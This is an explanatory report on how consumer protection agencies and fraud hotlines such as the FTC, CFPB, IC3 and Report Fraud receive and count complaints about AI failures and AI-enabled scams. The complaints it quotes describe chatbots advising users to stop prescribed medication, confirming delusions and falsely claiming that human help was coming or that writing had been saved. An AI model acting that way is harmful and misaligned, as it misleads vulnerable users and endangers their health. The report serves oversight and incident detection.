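# Consumer protection agencies and fraud-reporting services as early detectors of AI failures

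## What outsiders can see when an AI system fails

Consumer protection agencies are public bodies that police dishonest or unsafe treatment of customers by businesses. Most take complaints, as do fraud hotlines, banks and campaign groups. Since chatbots came into wide use, some of these complaints have been about artificial intelligence, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot, money sent to a scammer who used a cloned voice, or a subscription that did not deliver what was advertised. They are useful beyond the individual case because the person complaining may know about a fault before the company does.

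An AI failure occurs when a deployed AI system causes harm, or nearly does, through its own behaviour or because its safeguards did not stop a misuse. Two companies may stand behind such a system: the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which puts the model into a product. Sometimes one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Any body outside the developer that learns of the harm is an external detector, whether it is an agency, a hotline, a bank, a consumer group or an independent researcher. Some of these bodies recur throughout the subject:

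- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, a broad standard that covers AI companies like any other business.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about American banks, lenders and other financial companies.
- State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, enforce state consumer law and take complaints of their own.
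- The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime, including fraud.
- In Britain the Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law, and Report Fraud, the successor to Action Fraud, takes reports from victims.
- In the EU, national consumer authorities do most of the enforcement, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models.
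- The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission enforces consumer law and runs Scamwatch, a reporting service for scams.

### Three kinds of "AI" complaint

The FTC keeps complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database it shares with other law enforcement agencies. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* drew on about 200 complaints against major AI companies, obtained through a public records request. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* drew on 93 complaints about ChatGPT from roughly one year, obtained through a separate request. Both sets mix very different kinds of complaints.

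Some complaints describe a faulty product. Two people told the FTC that ChatGPT had given them bad instructions. One said its instructions for feeding a puppy made the dog sick, and the other said its instructions for cleaning a washing machine caused burning skin. If the accounts are accurate, the fault was in the model's output.

In AI-enabled fraud, a criminal uses AI to deceive someone. A victim who hears a grandchild's voice on the telephone can describe the call and the payment, but usually doesn't know which software made the voice, or whether software made it at all. The victim's report is good evidence about the crime, but it becomes evidence of an AI failure only once someone identifies the tool and shows that its safeguards should have prevented the misuse.

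Consumers also report false claims about what a product does. One subscriber to Anthropic's Claude complained of paying $100 a month for usage limits advertised as ten times higher, but having sessions end after a few responses. Agencies have policed advertising for decades and know how to handle such a complaint, but they can learn little from it about the model, which may work exactly as its developer intended.

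Only complaints about misbehaviour bear directly on a fault in a model, and even these can overlap with complaints about false claims. A ChatGPT user in Pennsylvania complained that the chatbot had falsely said that human support staff were on the way and that it had saved the user's writing. This complaint describes both a misbehaving model and a false claim about the service, made by the model itself. Other complaints in the two sets don't concern an AI model at all. Some people lost money to fake ChatGPT sites, and others confused a cryptocurrency service with Elon Musk's company xAI. A count of complaints containing the word "AI" will include these too.

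### Competing definitions of an incident

From here on, this report uses an invented case. A man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks a wellness app's chatbot about side effects, and it advises him to stop taking the drug. He stops, and five weeks later he is in hospital with mania. His sister finds the conversation on his phone and complains to the FTC.

Whether this is an "AI incident" depends on the definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The last two columns of the table below show how each one applies to the invented case, first if the man had ignored the advice and then as it happened.

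| Definition | What it covers | Advice ignored | Man in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public catalogue | Alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, the intergovernmental economic body | Actual harm to which an AI system directly or indirectly leads | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC, another public repository | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Doubtful | Only if it becomes public |
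| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, grave disruption of infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | No | Probably |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Catastrophic harm, injury from loss of control or from stolen model weights, and some deception of the developer by its model | No | No |

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. The "probably" in the EU row needs another caveat, because the EU AI Act's reporting duties, which come with deadlines, apply to "high-risk" systems and the largest general-purpose models, and a wellness app might be neither. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, object that the EU definition leaves out many harms that are serious by common-sense standards.

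For early detection, the most important difference between definitions is whether they include near misses. The chatbot's answer is equally faulty whether or not the man follows it, but a definition that requires actual harm excludes the case where he ignores it, which would give a warning without anyone being hurt. Sidhu and colleagues also note that nobody has agreed whether the same model giving the same advice to a thousand people counts as one incident or a thousand.

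### From harm to correction

For the sister's complaint to change anything, someone must notice the harm, attribute it to its cause, and report it. The report must then be pooled with others and analyzed, and the problem investigated and corrected. The process can fail at any of these steps.

Outsiders can see a failure only after its harm leaves a trace. If the man had stopped his lithium and stayed well for a year, no hospital or agency would have had anything to record, and other users would have kept getting the same advice.

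Noticing the failure is hard. Bipolar disorder often relapses, and patients stop lithium for many reasons, so a doctor has little cause to ask about a chatbot. The man himself may not object, since the answer persuaded him. A real hospital report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), shows how late doctors can learn that an AI was involved. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He did not at first report taking any medicines or supplements. His doctors and a poison control service worked out from his blood chemistry that he probably had bromide poisoning. He explained only as he improved that he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, after consulting ChatGPT.

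*Attribution* means linking the harm to a particular product, model and version, and the same doctors could not complete this step. They had no chat log, so they inferred from the timeline that the patient had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and carried no specific health warning. This showed that the model could give such an answer, but the doctors wrote that they would never know with certainty what the patient had read. In the case of the man on lithium, his sister knows the name of the app but probably not whose model it uses, and the deployer may have changed models since.

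Someone must then *report* the failure to a body that can use the report. In March 2025 a mother in Utah filed a complaint much like the invented one. She said ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She wanted help stopping it and had been unable to find a contact number for the company. Most people in her position probably tell no agency. Even fraud, where the loss is a sum of money, is underreported. Americans over 60 reported losing $3 billion in 2025, while the FTC estimated their losses at $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026).

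*Pooling* brings separate reports together. Five months after the Utah complaint, Psychiatric Times (2025) described a woman with severe mental illness whom ChatGPT had persuaded that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. The two accounts are very similar, but one was in a government database and the other in a professional magazine. The case of the man on lithium might be recorded in a hospital file and in a message to the app's support inbox. Official channels can also scatter reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that serious-incident reports in the EU go to national authorities or to the AI Office, depending on the type of system, and that no one has a mandate to consolidate them.

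Even in a single database, relevant complaints can be hard to find and interpret. The useful part of a complaint is the narrative, the free-text account of what happened, but the person writing it may say "mental health app" and never mention AI. Raw counts are misleading on their own because they depend on how many people use a product and how willing they are to report problems, as well as on how often it causes harm. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Gizmodo counted 93 complaints about it. Outsiders also have less information than the agency. The FTC removed personal details to protect the people who had complained, so Gizmodo couldn't verify any of the accounts.

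Agencies open investigations sparingly. The FTC does not respond to each complaint. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to direct its investigative resources, but did not say whether it was using any to investigate an AI service. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the agency has since confirmed it is investigating those two companies and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The FTC declined further comment, so it is unclear whether complaints played any part.

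*Correction* can mean a retrained model, a new filter, a warning or a refund, or there may be no change at all. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the service terms, which say ChatGPT is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A correction might also fail to reach the man on lithium, because the wellness app could keep running the old version after the developer fixed its model.

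### What the developer sees

A developer that runs its own chatbot can hold nearly everything the bromide doctors lacked, including the prompts, outputs, times and model version. It also has automated flags. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers: filters and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "self-harm") screen conversations as they happen, slower classifiers re-examine the flagged ones, and other monitors periodically review the logs.

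Developers can sometimes see warning signs long before outsiders do. OpenAI first flagged the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's ChatGPT conversations in June 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The attack came on February 10, 2026. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits accuse OpenAI's global affairs team of blocking recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Either way, a complaint hotline had no access to those conversations.

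Developers seldom see what happens after a chat ends. In the logs, a man who stops using the app because he is bored looks much like one who stops because he is in hospital. Financial losses are also hard to trace. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT to run romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI could see translated messages to targets, forged passports, a fake trading interface and records of workers' debts, but it lists the total losses as "unknown". The scammers' messages suggested hundreds of targets and individual losses in the thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify. A bank or a fraud hotline might have known the exact amounts without learning that ChatGPT was involved.

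Harm that involves several companies' products is even harder for one company to see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that some operators use different AI models at different stages of their work. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes between the developer, the host that runs the model on its servers, and the application provider that deals with the user. Each holds different records, and customers expect the host to keep their records private. When someone downloads an open model and runs it on a private machine, there may be no company log.

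There is a similar gap in what developers write about risk. They write mostly about bias and technical limits, and comparatively little about what a criminal might do with the model. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared risk statements in model cards, the documentation pages for models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. Malicious use made up 4% of the risks that developers mentioned but over 22% of the recorded incidents, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. The comparison is imperfect because many cards copy others and the database relies on news reports, which favour dramatic events.

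The best-known figure on who first notices AI failures comes from a narrower setting, Microsoft's cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the company's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Human reports were also less likely to be false alarms (6.6%, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts). Chen and colleagues attribute the high human share partly to immaturity, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview and many monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, so the share may well have fallen since.

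Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as evidence of systemic gaps in automated detection. That seems fair for cloud operations, but the figure is much weaker support for the idea that consumers spot AI harms before companies do. The "people" counted include the provider's own engineers as well as customers, and service faults are not the same as harms to consumers. In the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 49.8% were degraded performance, such as slow or failing services, and 35.7% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output or a malfunctioning content filter. This last group is closest to the lithium case, where a monitor that watches for failed requests would have logged the advice to stop taking lithium as a success. Users often had to report such faults themselves because the service had returned its answer without an error.

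## How consumer complaint databases receive reports about AI products

A consumer agency cannot look up the conversation behind a complaint, as a developer can, so its staff depend on what the user writes. The FTC pools complaints in Consumer Sentinel for investigators to search, and the person who complained usually hears nothing more. The CFPB sends most complaints to the company and expects a response. Both systems are older than ChatGPT, and neither appears to have a field for the name or version of an AI model.

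### Filing a complaint with the FTC

Suppose the sister of the man on lithium reports the wellness app to the FTC. She can use the ReportFraud website or phone a call centre, where staff ask the same questions. The FTC (2024) estimates that a report takes about five minutes online and nine by phone.

*Report Fraud to the FTC* (2026), a guide from the Justice Department's National Elder Fraud Hotline, explains how to fill in the FTC's form. The sister first picks a category, such as "An Impersonator" or "Sweepstakes, Prize, Lottery". Hers would probably be "Something Else". She then enters the names, telephone numbers and companies involved, the date and any money sent, and describes what happened in a comments box. She may stay anonymous. She cannot attach documents, so she would have to type out the chatbot's advice from her screenshots to include it. She gets a report number at the end,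 but the FTC will not phone her to discuss the report.

These questions suit fraud because telephone numbers, badge numbers and payment methods help an investigator find a scammer. An investigator looking for a fault in a chatbot would want the product, the model version, the time of the conversation and the exact exchange. The guide mentions no field for an AI product, model or version, and neither does the list of personal and other data in the FTC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Sentinel Network Services (SNS)* (2025). Both documents only summarise the form, so it could have such a field that they leave out. In practice the sister would put the app's name in the company field and anything she knew about the model in the comments.

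The FTC also sorts reports by subject. Its October 2024 list has 98 subcategories, and none is for AI or chatbots. The table below matches some AI complaints to the nearest definitions on the list.

| Complaint | Where it might go |
|---|---|
| A chatbot advises a patient to stop a medicine | Miscellaneous Medical; Phone Devices, Accessories & Services (which covers apps); Other Misc. |
| A caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild | Family & Friend Imposters |
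| A paid chatbot plan cuts the user off early | Computer Equipment & Software |
| A chatbot repeats personal details that the user had deleted | Privacy & Data Security |
| A fake ChatGPT site takes a payment | Business Imposters; Online Shopping |

Complaints about a single chatbot could end up in half a dozen places, some of which also hold complaints about keyboards. Fraud investigators care more about the trick than the software, so it makes sense for them to group cloned-voice calls with other impostor calls. But an analyst couldn't count AI complaints from the categories alone and would have to search for company names and for words in the complaint narratives.

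### Who can search Consumer Sentinel

The sister's report is one of millions that Sentinel receives each year. According to the FTC's written testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), Sentinel received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with reported losses of $15.9 billion. In 2024 it received 6.5 million reports of all kinds, fraud and otherwise, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). At that volume, the 93 ChatGPT complaints that Gizmodo obtained for roughly one year are about one in every 70,000 reports.

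The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025), a newsletter for Sentinel members, reports that the database has not taken complaints about credit bureaus from the CFPB or the Better Business Bureaus since November 2024. A fall in the yearly total of complaints after that date could simply reflect this change.

Many of the reports come from other organisations. According to the FTC's testimony, there are nearly 180 data sources, including the FBI's IC3, the Postal Inspection Service, many state attorneys general and Canada's Competition Bureau. Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union sent 60,000 reports directly in 2025, while Apple, LinkedIn and Zelle link their customers to the FTC's website. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) lists Visa and HSBC's American bank among more recent contributors. Neither document names OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI as a contributor, so complaints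 made to those companies' support desks may not reach Sentinel unless people complain again elsewhere.

A company can upload complaints but cannot search the database, which is open only to law enforcement agencies that have signed confidentiality agreements. It had over 2,600 law enforcement users in 2024, according to the FTC's privacy assessment. These users can search by company, address, telephone number, location or type of scam, narrow the results with keywords, and set alerts for new complaints that match a search. JD Supra's *FTC Tracking of Privacy Complaints* describes two other tools, a "Top Violator" report and a "Surge" report, that the FTC uses to track suspicious-looking companies.

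Complaint databases work best when complaints name the same company. If ten people complain about ten different wellness apps, each app has one complaint and none stands out, even if all ten run on the same model. An investigator would have to notice that the complaints were similar and then find out who supplied the model. If all ten people had used ChatGPT, a search for OpenAI would probably find their complaints in seconds.

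According to the FTC's testimony, Sentinel data has started or helped build many of the agency's fraud cases. The AI cases cited there concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do or how much money customers could make with it. Those are familiar advertising cases, and a chatbot that gives dangerous advice fits that category less easily. The FTC may also pass a report to the company concerned if it thinks this would help resolve the complaint. A developer might learn of a problem this way, but only if someone at the agency picks out the report. The FTC deletes reports after five years.

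### Sending the complaint to the company

The CFPB normally forwards complaints to the company concerned. Consumers name a bank, lender or other financial company, and in a 2014 copy of its complaint form, the bureau said it would send that company some of their information in most cases. It also warned that it might be unable to act on anonymous complaints. Companies have traditionally had 15 days to respond and up to 60 days to give a final answer. The CFPB changed the system in 2026, amid rising complaint volumes and complaints written with AI.

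The man on lithium falls outside this system because a wellness app is not a financial product. A borrower would be covered if a bank's chatbot told her she could skip a payment without a fee and the bank then charged her one. Her complaint to the CFPB would reach the bank, which holds both her account records and the chat log and could check within minutes what its chatbot told her. An FTC investigator could not do that from a Sentinel report.

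The bank's cheapest response is to refund the fee and close the complaint, which satisfies the borrower but leaves the chatbot unchanged. The developer of the underlying model may never hear about the problem, because the CFPB sends the complaint to the company the consumer names, and the borrower has dealt only with the bank. When she complained, she chose a financial product and a type of problem, neither of which identifies the model. For the developer to find out, someone at the bank would have to decide that the supplier was at fault and say so.

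The CFPB's design is also awkward for relatives. The 2014 form warned people who complained on someone else's behalf that the bureau might need that person's signed permission. Sentinel just records both people's details. This difference matters for chatbot harm because the person affected may not think anything is wrong. For example, a son who has come to believe that his parents are dangerous is unlikely to sign a form for his mother.

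The two systems overlap because the CFPB contributes its complaints to Sentinel, except those about credit bureaus, so an FTC investigator could find the borrower's complaint too. An agency can both forward a complaint to the company and pool it with others, and doing both seems clearly better for early detection.

### What people told the FTC about ChatGPT

Because Sentinel is closed to the public, most of what outsiders know about its AI complaints comes from journalists' records requests. WIRED reported in October 2025 on 200 complaints about ChatGPT from January 2023 to August 2025. Gizmodo's 93 complaints fall largely or wholly within the same period, and FedScoop's roughly 200 cover ChatGPT and other companies' products. Adding the three figures would almost certainly count some complaints twice. No comparable set from 2026 appears to be public.

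Seven of the 200 complaints that WIRED obtained, or 3.5%, alleged delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. Neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop gives a breakdown, but ordinary consumer problems are easy to find in both sets, such as subscriptions that people could not cancel, payments to fake ChatGPT sites, and unexpected usage limits. Gizmodo chose to print mostly complaints about mental health, so its article illustrates those complaints well but is a poor guide to how common they are.

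The printed complaints vary widely in how useful they would be to an investigator. The Utah mother's complaint, from March 2025, is a short paragraph in the third person ("The consumer is reporting on behalf of her son"), which suggests that a call-centre worker typed it while she talked. It doesn't name the medication or the version of ChatGPT, and it doesn't quote anything the chatbot wrote. Her son had been using her computer, so she may have been able to retrieve the conversation, but the complaint doesn't indicate that anyone asked her about it.

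A user in Washington state supplied far more detail. The complaint gives a date in April 2025, the length of the session (57 minutes and 71 exchanges), the subscription tier and the model, which the user identified as GPT-4-turbo. The user had asked ChatGPT to confirm that they were not hallucinating. It did so repeatedly, then said later in the session that those assurances might themselves have been hallucinations. The complaint resembles a proper bug report, and OpenAI could presumably have used it to find the conversation. But it is also described as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT helped to write it. If so, the model name may also have come from ChatGPT, and chatbots can be wrong about which model they are.

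A Virginia user in their early sixties described several weeks of conversations with ChatGPT about what they believed was a real crisis. ChatGPT had produced stories of murder investigations, surveillance and plans to assassinate the user. When the user asked whether the stories were real, it either said yes or answered in poetic language that seemed to confirm them. The user wrote that they had been awake for more than 24 hours, in fear for their life.

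Other complaints are harder to classify. A Florida user objected that ChatGPT had simulated intimacy and spiritual guidance without warning, and felt manipulated on realising it was all synthetic. This user was distressed but not obviously delusional. The Pennsylvania user whom ChatGPT had told to expect human help reported dangerously high blood pressure while waiting for it. Both would belong in a count of "psychological harm" but probably not in a count of delusions, so a figure like seven in 200 depends a good deal on which category the analyst uses.

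FedScoop's set includes other kinds of faults. One user said ChatGPT brought up their name and school after they had cleared its memory and checked that the settings showed nothing saved. Another accused xAI's Grok of spreading an antisemitic libel about a video of a rabbi. Several people were upset that OpenAI had withdrawn an older model, GPT-4o. One had used it in work on mental recovery and could no longer reproduce the results with GPT-5. Another reported shaking, being unable to eat and needing a change of psychiatric medication after losing an "AI partner". The users upset about GPT-4o did name the versions, no doubt because they were complaining about the change. People misled by a chatbot have less reason to notice which version they were using.

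Some complainants had tried to contact the company first, or wanted to. The Utah mother could not find a telephone number for OpenAI. The Claude subscriber wrote that Anthropic's support staff had not answered repeated messages. The Virginia user asked the FTC to have a human representative of OpenAI contact them immediately. For people like these, the FTC was partly a substitute for customer service. When a developer's support is poor, some users therefore report faults to an agency that will not normally pass the reports on to the developer. The number of complaints about a company also partly reflects how hard its staff are to reach.

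### State, local and cross-border complaints

State and local agencies also take complaints, and many of them try to settle each one. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Agency Survey Report 2025* (2026) drew on responses from 25 agencies, 14 of them state agencies and the rest run by counties or a city. These agencies handled over 310,000 complaints in 2025. Cars were the most common subject for the tenth year in a row, followed by housing and professional services.

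AI is not among the top ten complaint categories, or among the 13 categories the federation's researchers used to group the agencies' own labels. This is weak evidence that complaints about AI are rare. The agencies have no shared set of categories, so a complaint about a chatbot might be filed under retail at one agency and healthcare at another. The survey also asked each agency for only its ten largest categories, which would leave out a small but growing one.

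These agencies are best at mediation. A staff member contacts the business, asks for its side and pushes for a refund or repair. This often works even when the consumer has got nowhere. In one Maryland case, a car manufacturer refused to respond to the owner of a defective vehicle until the attorney general's office got involved, and then replaced the vehicle. Mediation would suit the Claude subscriber's complaint. It would also put the lithium complaint in front of someone at the wellness app, which the FTC might never do. But a mediator's job ends when the two sides agree, and an agreement with one family might not change what the chatbot tells other users.

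Complaint offices also have limited capacity. Each complaint handler at Connecticut's consumer protection department manages about 75 cases at a time, and Howard County in Maryland kept its files on paper until it recently built a new database. Few offices of this kind could test a language model. Colorado's Department of Law hired a technologist in 2025 to help investigate complaints and advise on new technology, which seems more useful for AI complaints than adding another category to a form. Mercer County in New Jersey now lets consumers attach documents to complaints about local businesses. The FTC's national form still lacks that option, even though documents are most of the evidence in a dispute about what a chatbot wrote.

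Consumers outside the United States can also complain through econsumer.gov, a service for disputes in which the buyer and the company are in different countries. The International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network, a group of government agencies from many countries, runs the service. A person in Germany or Japan could use it to report a problem with an American chatbot, and the form is available in both languages. According to the FTC's privacy assessment, these complaints go straight into Sentinel. Agencies in the other member countries can also read them, along with any contact details the complainant gave. Those agencies can read cross-border complaints filed through the FTC's own website or call centre too, but the FTC first removes all identifying information except the complainant's country of residence. An agency that needs more for an investigation must apply to the FTC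 for it. A German agency could therefore contact somebody in Germany who had reported harmful advice through econsumer.gov, but would need the FTC's help to identify the same person if they had used the FTC's form.

### What a single complaint can establish

A complaint is good evidence that a particular person made a particular allegation by a particular date. The Utah mother contacted the FTC in March 2025, so from that month the US government held a report that ChatGPT had advised someone against taking prescribed medication, whether or not the agency acted on it. The date can later help settle whether outsiders noticed a fault before its developer acknowledged it.

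The FTC does not verify reports before adding them to Sentinel, and each report gives only the complainant's side. Some claims would be easy to check, since a subscriber's bank statement shows what they paid and an archived advertisement shows what the company promised. Claims about a conversation depend on the transcript, which may not survive. One of FedScoop's complainants wrote that ChatGPT had confessed to making an obscene joke during a conversation about the death of their child. They were so appalled that they deleted the app and every conversation, and kept only screenshots. Deleting the conversations is understandable, but it destroys much of the evidence that an investigator would need.

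Even a complete transcript would not establish whether ChatGPT made the son's delusions worse, as his mother believed. It could confirm that ChatGPT told him not to take his medication, which would itself be a fault worth correcting, but not whether he would have stopped taking it anyway or how ill he would have been without ChatGPT.

Complaints about chatbots have a weakness that complaints about cars and banks don't, because a chatbot can appear to confess. The Pennsylvania user reported that ChatGPT had admitted to misleading them because it was programmed to put the brand before customers' well-being. Another complainant told the FTC that ChatGPT had admitted to being dangerous and to being programmed to deceive. Unlike an employee's admissions, these are weak evidence of how the company designed the product, since a language model can produce a plausible confession when a user presses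 for one. They are still evidence of what the chatbot wrote, and a product that tells distressed customers it harmed them on purpose has a fault of some kind.

Investigators can't simply discard the complaints that sound least credible. After about 18 days of intensive use, a user in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing more than 240 inventions and a "soulprint", and ended the complaint by asking for help and describing feeling very alone. The intellectual property claim is hopeless, but the complaint may be among the more informative in the set, as a possible sign that long conversations with a chatbot had fed someone's false beliefs. A reviewer who screened for coherent allegations would throw it out, along with many reports from people in a similar state.

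In most of these cases, the best evidence is the company's own log of the conversation. The Virginia user seems to have understood this and listed "a full investigation into my conversation logs" first among their requests to the FTC, but the Sentinel process does not require OpenAI to conduct one.

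## What fraud hotlines record about AI-enabled scams

The Virginia user had an account with OpenAI, so the company could have looked for the conversation. Most victims of AI-enabled fraud have no such link to a developer, because the criminal used the AI and the victim saw or heard only a video, a voice or a message. Many of them contact fraud hotlines, whose forms and staff are mainly there to help trace money.

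### How IC3 handles a report

In June 2026, the text of IC3's online form for reporting fraud contained no question about AI. The form has seven steps. A woman who wired $9,000 to a stranger after a caller with her grandson's voice begged for bail money would give her own details, enter the payment, add whatever she knew about the caller and describe the incident in at most 3,500 characters. The payment step is by far the most detailed, with boxes for routing numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and the street address of a cryptocurrency ATM.

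A victim who has a recording of the call can't attach it to her IC3 complaint. IC3's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells people to keep chat transcripts, emails and other evidence in case an investigating agency asks for them. *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a tip sheet for victims from the Office for Victims of Crime, says that payment details and the scammer's contact details matter most and that a long account of the scam is not helpful. This is sensible advice for a victim who wants her money back, but that account is the one place where she would naturally mention that the voice sounded slightly wrong.

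IC3's analysts then review the complaint and may give it a crime type and adjust the reported loss. They combine related complaints into referrals for police and other agencies, according to IC3's brochure, and can alert banks quickly enough to freeze a payment. IC3 doesn't investigate cases itself, and the woman will probably hear nothing more from it.

Freezing payments works fairly well. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes 3,900 incidents in which IC3's recovery team tried to stop a payment. The team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. In March 2025 it had a bank freeze an account after a Missouri home buyer received a fake email with instructions to wire over $1.3 million there. A month later an Oregon city government reported losing more than $6 million, and the team traced the money to the same account. The receiving bank, already alert to the problem,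 contacted the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

The team could connect those two complaints because they shared an account number. But two people deceived with the same voice-cloning tool may have no shared detail to report on the form.

### The first count of AI complaints

The FBI's report on 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, April 2026). Of 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) were labeled "AI Related". These accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.877 billion in losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

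Investment scams explain most of that difference. The table shows the main crime types among the AI complaints.

| Crime type | AI complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | AI losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million |
| Confidence or romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
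| Personal data breach | 1,204 | 1.8% | $18.8 million |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million |
| Phishing or spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |

In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment. Investment scams account for 71% of losses from AI-enabled scams. "Distress" scams, such as calls from a fake grandson, are probably the best-known use of voice cloning and cost victims just over $5 million.

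The crime types in the FBI's AI tables add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves 40% of the AI complaints without a listed type. Among complaints of all kinds, about 24% have no listed type. The gap in the AI tables is odd because the FBI says the "AI Related" label becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type.

The label applies to any complaint in which the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI or that the AI affected the outcome.

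### Why the count is both too high and too low

If a man loses $200,000 to a fake trading platform that advertised "AI trading software", he will probably mention the software in his complaint. The complaint would then fit the definition, and his entire loss would count as AI-related, even if the software never existed and a person typed every message to him. This is most likely to happen with investment scams, which make up most of the total.

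Other complaints could qualify because the victim wrongly guessed that the scammer had used AI. A stolen photograph can look like a generated one, and a human impersonator on a bad phone line can sound synthetic. Read literally, the definition would also cover a complaint in which the victim wrote that ChatGPT had warned them about the scam.

The count must also miss many cases. The woman who heard her grandson may never learn whether the caller used a cloned voice or was a good mimic. AI is even harder to detect in written messages, because a fluent email doesn't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Only 0.4% of phishing complaints mention AI, although chatbots are well suited to writing phishing emails. If victims always noticed AI, the table would mean that criminals used it about fourteen times as often in investment scams as in phishing, which is hard to believe.

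The FBI also concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. It bases this on the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the more than $8 billion that investment scams cost in total. This is weak evidence, because the gap would be the same if the criminals in the remaining cases had used no AI.

Operation Level Up, in which the FBI uses complaint data to find people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam, provides better but still indirect evidence. The FBI notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. Those victims are unlikely to have noticed any use of AI in the scam.

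Age may matter too. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else, yet they suffered 39% of the AI-related losses. Their lower rate may be because they are worse at spotting synthetic media or because the scams aimed at them use less of it. Finding out would require examining the recordings and messages behind a sample of complaints, but IC3 doesn't collect them. For now, the $893 million is best read as the amount lost by people whose complaints mentioned AI.

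### Counts in other countries

Britain's count is far smaller. The City of London Police, which run Report Fraud, found 956 reports in 2025/26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 a year earlier. Losses in these reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. A presentation by Report Fraud (2026) puts all reported fraud losses at £2.6 billion in 2024/25. Although the two figures cover different years, they suggest that the AI reports make up roughly 0.4% of losses, less than a tenth of IC3's share.

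It seems unlikely that criminals use AI ten times less in Britain, especially as an estimated 70% of fraud has an international element, according to the same presentation. The definitions probably explain much of the difference, since a victim can mention AI without identifying it as a factor in the crime. It's unclear from the police announcement whether victims were asked about AI or raised it unprompted.

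The fivefold rise is also hard to interpret. The second year's figure spans two reporting systems, because Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025, with a new contact centre and online reporting tool, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Report Fraud*. Victims may also have become more likely to suspect AI. In one of the police's examples, a victim invested after watching a video of a celebrity endorsing a scheme, and only later saw warnings that the video was probably AI-generated. Without those warnings, the report might never have been counted as AI-related, so the count partly depends on how widely such warnings circulate.

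Some victims told the police that criminals had cloned voices to get past telephone banking security. Victims are not normally on these calls, so their claims are usually guesses that only the bank's recordings could confirm.

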